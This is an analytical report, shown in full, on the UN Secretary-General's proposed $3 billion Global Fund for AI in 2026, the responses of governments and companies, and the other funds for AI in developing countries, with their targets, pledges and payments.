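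A company can buy as much renewable electricity over a year as its data centres consume and still run them on gas when the wind drops at night. Guterres did not say whether this would satisfy his request. Publishing the footprints would be much easier to do by 2030 and would at least let outsiders see what was happening. He complained in London that communities are often "left in the dark" about the effects of the data centres built around them.

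The same principle would apply to what the Fund bought. In the 2025 financing report, Guterres wrote that each country's minimum computing infrastructure should use energy in line with international climate commitments. A national AI centre that runs diesel generators during power cuts would fit badly with that, so the Fund might have to pay for solar panels and batteries as well as chips. If a country rents computing power instead, the supplier chooses the machines' location and power source, and a small customer has little influence over either.

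### Workers and children

Guterres asked for investment in workers "so AI augments human potential – not replaces it". Whether a tool meets this aim can depend on the employer, since a clinic could use the same scan-reading software to help a nurse or to replace one. Guterres did not say who should invest or how much. At the side event he suggested that scientific evidence could give countries early warning of effects on jobs, so they could prepare. The 2025 financing report went further, saying that governments had to retrain people whose jobs automation affects. Some of the Fund's money for skills could go to this retraining, but that would leave less for training engineers and teachers of AI.

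His last demand was for protection from exploitation, manipulation and abuse, and he said that "no child should be a test subject for unregulated AI". In Shanghai he went further, saying that no AI system should reach a child before it had been proved safe. Developers would then have to provide that proof in advance instead of fixing products after complaints. He did not say what would count as proof or who would judge it.

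This could affect the Fund directly, because education is one of the fields where Guterres expected countries to try out AI. Before testing an AI tutor in its schools, a government would need evidence that the tutor was safe for children in the language they speak. Many languages do not have these safety tests yet, and somebody would have to pay local teachers and engineers to write them.

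## February to July 2026: responses from governments and companies

No government or company appears to have pledged money to the Fund at the New Delhi summit. Many agreed with Guterres that poorer countries needed better access to AI, but those that offered help mostly chose to give it through their own programmes. Five months later, Guterres was still preparing recommendations for the Fund.

### The New Delhi Declaration

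The summit's joint declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention the Fund or any sum of money. It also does not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, although Guterres had promoted both in his speech.

The signatories agreed that AI resources should be more affordable. They took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary and non-binding framework for wider access to basic AI resources, as well as a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic language, "taking note" means acknowledging something without necessarily endorsing it. A health ministry could use the collection to find a good screening tool, but it would still have to pay for the computers and staff.

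Ninety countries signed, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A policy brief from the South Centre gives the total as 92 countries, which seems to include the two organisations. The signatories include the United States, China and Russia, but not Nigeria, Pakistan or South Africa.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration after not signing the Paris summit's statement the previous year, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes. Signing was probably easier this time because the New Delhi text was entirely voluntary and gave the UN no new role. The declaration might have received fewer signatures if it had included a paragraph supporting a UN fund.

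### Support without money

*India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for responsible governance of AI and for its "democratization". President Emmanuel Macron said France would use its presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to promote "bridging rather than dividing". Rediff's *Macron calls for India-France push on responsible AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted digital tools to make Africa stronger. Both leaders' aims were close to Guterres's, but neither statement committed money to his Fund.

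The European Union signed the declaration and had welcomed the Scientific Panel a week earlier. In the General Assembly, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea. Cyprus asked the Panel's members to uphold their scientific excellence and independence, according to the United Nations record. These governments are among the donors a new fund would most need, but their support for an inexpensive panel of experts did not reliably show that they would pay for computers.

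China has mostly offered training. It set up a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal club of countries interested in AI capacity-building. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that in about two years the group has held four open meetings and three workshops in China, bringing together nearly 200 representatives. Workshops can help officials write better policies, but a country needs much more to reach the minimum Guterres described.

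Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the South Centre brief describes, leading AI companies agreed to help explain how people use AI in practice and to strengthen the testing of models in more languages and cultures. The commitments included no money for the Fund, and companies report their own progress. Better tests would help a team adapting a model to Sesotho, and a fund might otherwise have to pay for them.

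Companies did promise large sums for their own projects. The summit produced $250 billion in investment pledges for AI infrastructure in India, according to EnterpriseAM, more than 80 times what Guterres wanted for the Fund. Microsoft said it expected its spending on AI for poorer countries to reach $50 billion by 2030. Investors choose where their money goes and expect a return, so this money will tend to go to countries like India, which have many customers and engineers, before it reaches countries in tier 0.

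### The United States and UN governance

The United States was the most outspoken critic of the UN's work on AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led its delegation to the India AI Impact Summit. Senior officials from the State and Commerce departments joined him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

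Kratsios argued that governments should make AI policy locally, because people in different places have different needs. He thought a focus on speculative risks protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that officials could use safety, climate or equity as an excuse to centralise power, which would make it easier for tyrants to use AI for control. He named the Global Dialogue among the forums that maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

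The point about established companies has some merit. A large company can pay lawyers to deal with complicated rules, while a start-up in Nairobi may not be able to. But neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can make rules, and a fund could pay for training and computing time without regulating anyone.

Kratsios did not mention the Fund, but he agreed with much of Guterres's diagnosis. He said that developing countries were falling behind and faced two extra barriers, a lack of financing and technical skill. He proposed that they buy American technology with American help. He announced AI programmes at several US agencies and a new World Bank fund, to help countries pay "as they import the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills would help put the systems to use.

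This help has advantages for a government that wants a working system soon. The agencies already exist, and Kratsios said buyers would own what American companies built and could keep their data at home. But the Export-Import Bank, one of the agencies he named, mainly offers loans and guarantees, which are poorly suited to a country in tier 0. The help is also tied to American products, whereas a grant from a pooled fund could in principle let Lesotho rent American chips, fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model and hire South African trainers.

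The United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February and, with Paraguay, voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's 40 members. Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission to the UN, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and wanted it to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

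Lovelace's criticism of the selection process was reasonable. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, but the Assembly voted on Guterres's list as a whole, so a government that objected to one name could only reject all 40 or abstain. Ukraine abstained for this reason. Britain, which supported the Panel, asked its members to publish their working procedures.

The fear of authoritarian influence is harder to assess. Two of the Panel's 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, but two are American, and members serve as individuals. A government could still put pressure on an expert who lives under its control. But it would have to influence many more than three people to determine the Panel's conclusions, which would not be binding.

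American policy had changed greatly in two years. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for helping developing countries get access to the technology. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, which the Assembly adopted unanimously.

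This makes an American contribution to the Fund very unlikely under the present administration, though none of it is a formal refusal. The lack of American money would matter a lot for the $3 billion target. The United States accounted for about 40 per cent of the pledges at the latest summit of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, even after reducing its own pledge.

### Less aid and unpaid dues

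Other donors were cutting aid too. Official development aid fell to about $212 billion in 2024, after five years of growth. In June 2025, the month before Guterres published his financing options, the OECD projected that it would fall by another 9 to 17 per cent that year. A 9 per cent cut would be about $19 billion, more than six times the Fund's target.

The aid cuts would last more than a year, so donors could not simply wait for them to end. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. Britain decided to reduce its aid from 0.5 per cent of national income to 0.3 per cent by 2027, so its aid ministers would be looking for savings throughout 2026. A minister who gave $50 million to a new AI fund would probably have to take it from an existing programme and justify the choice to the clinics or schools that lost the money.

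The UN itself was short of cash. Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion in dues for the regular budget, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them that the money could run out by July. The Assembly had already cut the 2026 regular budget to about $3.45 billion. By early February, the United States owed roughly $2.2 billion, including its 2026 dues.

The UN's financial rules made the shortage worse. When the UN spends less than its approved budget, it has to credit the difference to members, even if some never paid. If the Assembly approves $100 but members pay only $80, the UN spends only $80. The rules treat the other $20 as savings and deduct it from members' future bills, although the UN never received it. Guterres asked governments to change these rules.

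Unpaid dues could hinder the Fund, even though they would not directly reduce its income, which was meant to come from voluntary contributions. Staff have to write the Fund's rules and negotiate with donors before any money arrives, and an organisation that is cutting posts has fewer people to do that. Some donors may also hesitate to entrust a new fund to an organisation in financial trouble, although a separate trustee could keep their money apart from the regular budget.

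### Geneva: evidence on unequal access

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They had proposed four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, AI divides, safety, and human rights with human oversight.

At the opening, Guterres asked governments to adopt an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test systems for children before release, with independent oversight. He also called for more public investment in AI. UN News' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that call under a heading that describes existing public funding as "a rounding error".

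The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report the same day. The Panel found that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, which gave delegates a common figure for the AI divide. The Panel will update the report during the year and add short briefs on particular subjects, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

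According to the Group of 77's (2026) summary of the Panel's evidence, countries differ in their capacity to govern AI as well as in their hardware, and AI could worsen existing inequalities without sustained investment in skills, institutions, data and infrastructure. This supports the mixture of spending Guterres had proposed, but does not show that a new UN fund would be the best way to pay for it.

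Languages are an example of why money for chips would not be enough. A speaker from the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues cited the Panel's finding that the performance gap between dominant and under-represented languages was not narrowing. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026) session, he said developers could not simply build AI for large groups of users and scale it down, because small communities have different data and habits. If he is right, each small language needs some research of its own, which could cost a lot per speaker.

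### Geneva: the discussion of money

The same session, on the afternoon of 6 July, was the obvious place to discuss the Fund. Pedro Manuel Moreno, acting head of UNCTAD, began by saying that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The Fund, at $750 million a year for four years, would add less than 0.1 per cent to that.

Moreno also said the boom could leave poorer countries further behind. AI, semiconductors, critical minerals and clean energy now receive half of the world's new investment, up from a fifth five years ago. The least developed and lower-middle-income countries receive only 10 per cent of the investment in these sectors, compared with 20 per cent in other industries. If those two percentages had stayed the same over the five years, the shift between sectors alone would have cut these countries' share of all new investment from 18 to 15 per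 cent.

He said a data centre needs power, water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data, all in the same place. If one is missing, investors go elsewhere. This supports the case for public money, because a country may have to fix several problems before private money arrives. But a grant from the Fund that fixes only one of them may not attract any investors.

Lesotho's representative said the main barrier in his country was data, followed by skills, although most people would name access to computing power. Public records there, he said, were scattered and poorly organised. He expected that solving the data and skills problems would create demand, and that "the demand will make compute available." That may be too optimistic for a small market, but it is consistent with the case for collecting data and training people before buying a cluster.

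El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, described what his government had gained by dealing directly with companies. It had distributed more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets to students, used Google's classroom software, and arranged for Elon Musk's company xAI to provide free AI tutors. Some students in mountain villages had no internet connection and used their laptops to play solitaire, until the government arranged satellite internet from Starlink, another Musk business. Governments can make deals like these much faster than a UN committee can act, but the deals leave schools dependent on a few suppliers, who could start charging or withdraw the service.

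Other governments described help they already gave or help they wanted. Japan said it was training engineers, officials and teachers in South-East Asia and Africa. South Africa asked for "investment mechanisms" that would let more countries take part in the AI economy. Ahm Bazlur Rahman, who heads a Bangladeshi organisation, came closest to describing the Fund. He called for sustainable and accessible financing and said "the fund" should support AI literacy in local languages, among other things. He did not say whether he meant the fund Guterres had proposed.

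Katharina Frey, director of a Swiss-backed research network, described a way to share computing power without a large fund. She said the network had connected African researchers forecasting weather for farmers with Swiss supercomputing centres. When it offered similar help to UN organisations in Geneva, it was "completely overrun" with requests. This arrangement is close to the exchange for in-kind contributions that Guterres suggested in 2025, and the demand suggests that such an exchange would have plenty of users.

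The opening panel did not discuss who should pay. Its moderator, Shiko Gitau, told the speakers they needed to talk about how to finance everything they had discussed, "at some point, maybe not here".

### What developing countries asked for

Developing countries were more direct in their written positions. In May, the Group of 77 and China (2026) called for "strengthened financing mechanisms" and for money that was adequate, predictable and easy to obtain. In Geneva, they made financing one of four priorities and asked governments to put the "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation. They cited Guterres's 2025 report but did not name the Fund in either statement.

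The wording would let a government satisfy the request without creating a fund, because the 2025 report also included bonds, debt swaps, development bank loans and a platform for coordinating donors. The G77 has well over a hundred members, from Brazil to Vanuatu, and they would not benefit equally from a fund that concentrated on tier 0. A general request is easier for all of them to support, but it is also easier for donors to agree to and then ignore.

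The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) was more specific and called for better access to financing for AI infrastructure, "including through the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI". This was clear support from the intended recipients' side, since the South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, though it contributes ideas rather than money.

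The South Centre's policy brief from May, whose authors wrote in their own names, cites industry estimates of $5 million to $6 million per megawatt for building a data centre at the cheaper end of the Asia-Pacific market. Building in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the world average, and a hot climate can raise maintenance costs by 15 to 25 per cent.

At $6 million per megawatt, the building and power equipment for a small cluster of a hundred chips, drawing about 150 kilowatts, would cost roughly $900,000. Small sites usually cost more per megawatt, so the real figure could be well above that, but a $33 million share of the Fund would still cover it. At the same rate, a 20-megawatt national data centre would cost $120 million excluding chips, so the Fund would need to resist requests for large data centres.

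### The capacity network

The UN had more success with a plan that required less money. On 5 July, the day before the Global Dialogue, national AI centres launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building at the World Trade Organization's building in Geneva. The fullest account, Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), comes from one of the network's members.

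The members come from 19 countries and organisations on four continents. Institutions from 12 countries and the African Union signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony. The countries were Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Viet Nam. Five are among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, and none of the 12 is a small island state.

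Centres from China, Senegal and India were among those that led almost two years of preparation, with support from the UN's technology office. The Chinese centre, the Global AI Innovation Governance Center at Fudan University in Shanghai, led the planning for an interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules, which gave China an early influence on how the network works. Fudan's account gives its own centre a prominent place, and the Senegalese and Indian centres may have done more than it describes.

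The members plan to develop shared courses and training, widen access to open computing and data infrastructure, and organise academic exchanges. They will pool expertise and other resources, but the launch did not create a fund for grants. The centre in Senegal could, for example, share a French-language course with the one in Guinea, but Guinea would still have to find the money for its teachers, electricity and computers.

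A lack of equipment could limit what people do with the training. Mills quotes an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips most used for AI. Microsoft paid roughly $22,000 for each of its advanced chips. At that price, another 1,000 would cost about $22 million, less than 1 per cent of $3 billion. Servers, power and staff would add a lot to that, but even a small fund could noticeably expand what the network's students could try.

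The network might also make a fund easier to run. Its centres could help decide what their countries need, and donors would have local institutions to work with. But a donor could now cite the network as proof that the UN was already dealing with capacity-building, and give the network course material instead of money.

### Shanghai: recommendations still to come

Guterres went from Geneva to Shanghai, where he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July. Chinese President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

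Guterres told them that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the capacity network. That is slightly more than the 19 countries and organisations represented at the network's launch, possibly because a country can nominate a centre before the centre joins. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he then said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, and asked governments to support both plans.

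Five months after New Delhi, the Fund was still a proposal. Guterres had set out financing options in July 2025 and a target in February 2026. He now promised recommendations but gave no date for them, and he announced no donor. His term as Secretary-General would end on 31 December, which left him less than six months to publish the recommendations, persuade governments and find the first contributions.

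There was a reasonable case for taking time over the Fund, because the 2025 report had not settled who would sit on the board, which countries would qualify or how donors would share the cost. A government can hardly ask its parliament for money without knowing these things. But Guterres had called for $3 billion before settling them, and supporters in New Delhi who wanted to contribute had no account to pay into and no finished plan to assess.

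### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

At the same Shanghai conference, China launched its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed at the previous year's conference. Mills, writing for a small trade site, reports that 29 countries signed up, most of them low- and middle-income.

The organisation emphasises technology transfer and economic development for developing countries, whereas Mills considers safety and human rights dominant in Western-led arrangements. Technology transfer could mean anything from a training course to access to a company's designs, so its value will depend on the specific agreements. Mills mentions no budget or grant programme, and joining does not guarantee that a country will receive computers.

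China has been building support for this approach since at least July 2024, when more than 140 countries co-sponsored its General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building. Many developing countries will welcome an organisation that starts from their need for technology, particularly while the United States is offering them help to buy American products and the UN has yet to open its Fund.

Mills goes too far in presenting the new organisation as a rival that attracts poorer countries faster than the UN can reach them. All UN members can take part in the Global Dialogue. The new organisation has made a modest start with 29 signatories, whereas the UN's Advisory Body found in 2024 that 118 countries were outside all the main international AI governance initiatives it examined. China is also working inside the UN system, where its centre helped set up the capacity network.

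The competition is more likely to be over resources. China is one of the few governments with the money, chips and engineers to make a large contribution to the Fund. If it gives its help through an organisation it founded, it will have more say over the projects and get more of the credit. The United States has a similar reason to prefer its export programme.

Recipient countries can use both the UN and the Chinese organisation, and could gain from having more than one offer. But each has its own meetings, forms and technical standards. A large ministry in Brazil can assign a different team to each, while in a country where only a handful of officials understand AI, the same people will have to deal with both.

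## Other money for AI in developing countries, 2024 to 2026

While Guterres looked for a first donor, governments, companies and foundations announced other funds with much the same purpose. Their targets add up to more than $70 billion, over 20 times the $3 billion he asked for in New Delhi. Almost all of that comes from two African plans that were still at an early stage in 2026.

### The UN's existing digital fund

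The oldest is the Digital Cooperation Fund, a pooled fund that the UN launched in 2023. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, chairs its steering committee. According to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), 12 donors, including Germany, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, had committed $8.6 million by March 2026.

These figures suggest how hard it would be for Guterres to raise the money, because the same UN office would be asking many of the same donors. The largest single commitment was $2 million, and it would take 1,500 commitments of that size to reach $3 billion. All 12 donors first signed up between November 2023 and October 2024. No new donor joined in the following 17 months, although the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in that period.

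The Digital Cooperation Fund does little of what Guterres wanted the Global Fund for AI to do. It pays for UN work on AI governance, open-source software and safeguards for digital public infrastructure, such as national systems for identity and payments. Nine countries are applying those safeguards and 16 more have asked for help with them. It is also raising money so that people from developing countries can travel to the Global Dialogue. Only UN organisations receive its money, and outside partners have to bring their own funding. A university in Lesotho, for example, could join one of its projects but could not get a grant to hire an engineer. The Advisory Body had criticised the Joint SDG Fund for the same restriction.

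### September 2024: Google and the American partnership

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $120 million Global AI Opportunity Fund at the UN's Summit of the Future, where governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. The Decoder's *Google commits $120 million to global AI education* reports that the fund works through nonprofits, which teach AI in local languages.

The Asian part of the fund has produced the most visible results. AVPN, a network of social investors, chose 49 organisations to receive grants, and Google added $12 million in May 2025, according to *Preparing Asia Pacific’s workforce for the AI future* (Gupta, 2025). A later $10 million for teachers brought Google's contribution in the region to $37 million. By then the programme had trained more than 500,000 workers and 11,000 small businesses, according to Google's *Putting educators at the center of AI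 learning*. If Google had already spent all of the earlier $27 million, the training cost at most $54 per worker. That is probably enough for a useful short course in using AI, but not for teaching someone to fine-tune a model.

The rest of the $120 million is harder to trace. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also runs a $75 million AI Opportunity Fund for the United States. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes both but does not specify whether the $75 million is part of the $120 million. If it is, the United States and Asia-Pacific account for $112 million, which leaves $8 million for the rest of the world, including Africa and Latin America.

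On 23 September 2024, Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Together they committed "more than $100 million" to computing access, training and local data in developing countries. *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (U.S. Department of State, 2024) lists offers ranging from $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models to over $12 billion from Microsoft for data centres, internet connections and training.

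The department did not explain how it reached $100 million, and it clearly left out Microsoft's investment. It may plausibly have counted only the $10 million that Google set aside for the partnership and one year of Nvidia's training programme. On that count, the companies other than Microsoft offered about $87 million, and the department planned to add $33 million.

Little of the $87 million was cash that a developing country could spend as it liked. IBM's share was the largest, at up to $45 million in expertise and technology for environmental projects by the end of 2028. Amazon gave $10 million in credits for its own cloud. Meta offered advertising credits, as well as grants and training for people using its Llama models. Over $12 million of the department's own $33 million was for using AI to promote democracy, human rights and justice, and only $10 million was directly for access to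 AI. All $33 million depended on Congress or on available funds.

The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI asked for expressions of interest by 31 January 2025, eleven days after Donald Trump returned to office. A year later, *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) described the partnership's status as unclear and called it "inoperational". USAID, which was to run one of the partnership's programmes, had closed. Some of the companies may have kept their promises on their own, but governments that had planned around the partnership could no longer count on it.

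### February 2025: Current AI

The French government, several foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce launched a nonprofit called Current AI at the Paris summit. It pays for AI tools and data that anyone can use for free. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported that Current AI had an initial endowment of $400 million and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

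It is not clear how much of the $400 million Current AI has received. An endowment is normally money that an organisation already holds, but in the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, one of the backers called this one an "investment". In July 2026, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* referred to "commitments", which donors may pay over several years. France provided €100 million. Current AI seems to have attracted few large donors since its launch, because 17 months later the total was still only a little over $400 million, or about 16 per cent of the target.

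In June 2026 Current AI gave its first grants, worth $3.2 million, or less than 1 per cent of the commitments, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants support data sets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their territory, and ways to audit AI systems. Current AI also developed a pocket-sized device with an Indian government language unit that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.

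Ayah Bdeir, its chief executive, dismissed the question of whether $3.2 million was enough, saying, "Scale is not always the measure." Her argument is reasonable for languages, because a few hundred thousand dollars can make a real difference to a language that companies have neglected. It would be a weak argument for a fund that was supposed to equip dozens of governments.

LINGUA Africa, a more recent programme from the Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, also concentrates on languages. It provides both money and computing power. Microsoft says the 26 chosen projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages in 47 African countries. Each grant is worth up to $250,000, so the total cannot exceed $6.5 million. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), a technical college in Arusha is building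 the first substantial data set for Tanzanian Sign Language, and a Nigerian group is working on models that can tell Hausa dialects apart. More than 800 organisations applied, and about 97 per cent were rejected.

### Two African plans worth $70 billion

Participants in the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025, set the largest funding target. They resolved to establish a $60 billion fund for start-ups, internet connections and other parts of an African AI industry. allAfrica reports that the fund is meant to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030.

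Three months after the resolution, Guterres warned that several recent announcements lacked clear funding sources. The Kigali fund also lacked a working board. A new Africa AI Council was supposed to oversee it under the leadership of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. Officials missed their first deadline for naming the council's members and then promised to finish in July 2025. In mid-January 2026 the council's structure and authority were still unclear, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

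The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi on 9 and 10 February 2026, just over a week before Guterres spoke in New Delhi. They aim to "mobilise" up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). In development finance, mobilising usually includes money from other lenders and investors, so the bank and UNDP would not have to supply the full $10 billion themselves. Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026) says the initiative would fund areas including entrepreneurship, regional data infrastructure, policy and skills.

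This plan is further along than the Kigali fund. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October that the initiative was starting work in five of Africa's 54 countries. East African Community governments have also agreed to set up their own regional AI fund.

The two plans imply very different costs per job. The AI 10 Billion Initiative would spend $250 for each of the 40 million jobs it promises, while the Kigali fund would spend $24,000 for each of about 2.5 million jobs created over five years. The nearly hundredfold difference suggests that the planners were counting very different things, or that they didn't calculate either figure carefully.

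### Targets, pledges and payments

Funders rarely separate money paid in from money promised, so the pledges below may include both. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Fund and launch date | Target | Pledged | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Cooperation Fund, 2023 | – | $8.6 million by March 2026 | – |
| Google's Global AI Opportunity Fund, September 2024 | $120 million | $120 million from Google, including at least some of its $37 million for Asia-Pacific | – |
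| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, September 2024 | Over $100 million | Over $100 million, much of it in kind | – |
| Current AI, February 2025 | $2.5 billion in five years | Over $400 million by July 2026 | $3.2 million in June 2026 |
| Kigali summit's Africa AI fund, April 2025 | $60 billion | – | – |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, February 2026 | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | – | – |
| LINGUA Africa, 2026 | – | Up to $6.5 million in grants | – |

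Government agencies also run programmes outside these funds. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) leads AI for Development, a partnership worth 110 million Canadian dollars, according to IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025). The European Union has allocated €500.5 million to research partnerships between African and European institutions. Okolo compares that with the much smaller American sums for AI, but does not say how much of the European money is for AI.

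American foundations have shown that they can give away money for AI quickly when the recipients are in their own country. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits, all in the United States, that would share $50 million, over 15 times Current AI's first grants. Humanity AI (2026) also limited a $10 million call for proposals to American organisations. A global fund would probably be slower, even with plenty of money, because checking ministries and universities in 92 countries is much harder than checking 163 charities in one.

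### Grants, credits and shares

Guterres proposed that the Fund give grants, approved by a committee that included recipients' representatives. Some of these funds also give grants, but the donors or their chosen partners usually make the decisions. Google relied on AVPN to pick recipients in Asia-Pacific. In the American partnership, each company decided what to offer. The African Development Bank and UNDP designed their initiative with private partners, although African governments have a say in it as members of the bank. The Kigali fund could give African governments more control than Guterres's plan would, if the council starts work.

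Cloud credits are the easiest thing for a technology company to give. Nvidia said that its start-up programme had brought companies in emerging economies more than $60 million in credits in 2024, six times what the company had promised to spend on training each year. Start-ups can do a lot with such credits, but they don't cover salaries, including those of engineers in government ministries.

The OpenAI Foundation's American grants, by contrast, are "unrestricted", and recipients can use any company's tools or none. A technology company's foundation can evidently give money without tying it to the company's products, so the Fund could reasonably ask for the same terms.

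Investors can provide far larger sums, but they want a return. In December 2024, the US government's development finance agency, alongside Google and the Finnish investor Finnfund, bought $90 million of shares in Cassava Technologies, an African company that uses Nvidia's technology. Okolo argues that this is a better model than selling finished products to Africa, because an African company owns the infrastructure and trains local people to run it. She is probably right about countries with enough paying customers, but those in tier 0 don't have enough.

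Private investment can also arrive late. Okolo, citing the news site Semafor, notes that Microsoft had not begun building a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya by January 2026, four months before it was due to open. Microsoft's $50 billion forecast, made around the time of the New Delhi summit, deserves some caution for the same reason.

An American deal with Zipline, a company that delivers medical supplies by drone, combines aid with sales. The State Department offered up to $150 million to expand the service in Africa, on condition that African governments sign contracts worth $400 million. Those governments would pay more than twice as much as the donor, which is a large expense for a heavily indebted health ministry even with the subsidy.

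### The 48 countries elsewhere

Guterres counted 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa that recent announcements might not cover, even if the Kigali fund reached all 54 African states. According to the United Nations financing report of July 2025, ten were least developed countries, and the other 38 were landlocked or small island states.

The arithmetic is roughly right. The UN listed 44 least developed countries at the time, 32 in Africa and 12 elsewhere, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Nepal, Tuvalu and Yemen. Guterres must have regarded two of the 12 as already covered, though he does not name them in his report. About 40 other countries outside Africa are on the UN's lists of landlocked and small island states, and he counted 38 of those.

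That means he counted nearly every country on the lists, whether or not it needed help. Several of the 38, probably including Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and the Bahamas, must be able to pay for their own AI programmes. The number that depend on outside grants is well below 48.

Google.org gave $5 million to a foundation that aims to teach basic AI skills to 5.5 million people in South-East Asia, or less than a dollar each. The region includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Someone in Cambodia can take a short course, but the country gets no computers, data or national AI centre. If being "covered" means getting help with the whole minimum that Guterres described, his claim still looks sound for the least developed countries outside Africa. Current AI can work anywhere, but Kenya, Lebanon and Brazil are not among the 92 vulnerable countries either.

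Donors also have reasons to prefer Africa. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) reports that China and the United States are competing for influence there and that several development agencies are investing heavily in African AI research. No comparable competition has brought AI funds to Haiti or Kiribati.

The first half of the claim is the weaker one. The Kigali fund has not reached 54 countries and had no functioning council nine months after the summit. The AI 10 Billion Initiative is beginning with five countries. About 40 of the 92 vulnerable countries are in Africa, and most of those are still waiting for funding too, so Guterres understated the gap by treating the African fund as if it were already working.

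Covering only the countries Guterres was worried about would cost much less than $3 billion. At an equal share of $33 million each, the ten least developed countries outside Africa would need $330 million, and all 48 countries would need about $1.6 billion.

### One fund or many

The first argument for leaving things as they are is speed. Google's programme had trained half a million people in Asia-Pacific before the UN had settled who would sit on the Fund's board. The people running a small programme can also choose its subject and partners without asking 193 governments. A health worker in northern Nigeria, for example, may need an AI system that handles the differences between Hausa dialects, which a UN steering committee seems unlikely to discuss in detail.

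Having many funders also limits the damage when one leaves. If all donors had pooled their money in a single AI fund in 2024, with the United States as the largest contributor, the change of government in Washington could have crippled the fund. Instead, the American partnership stalled while Google's courses continued.

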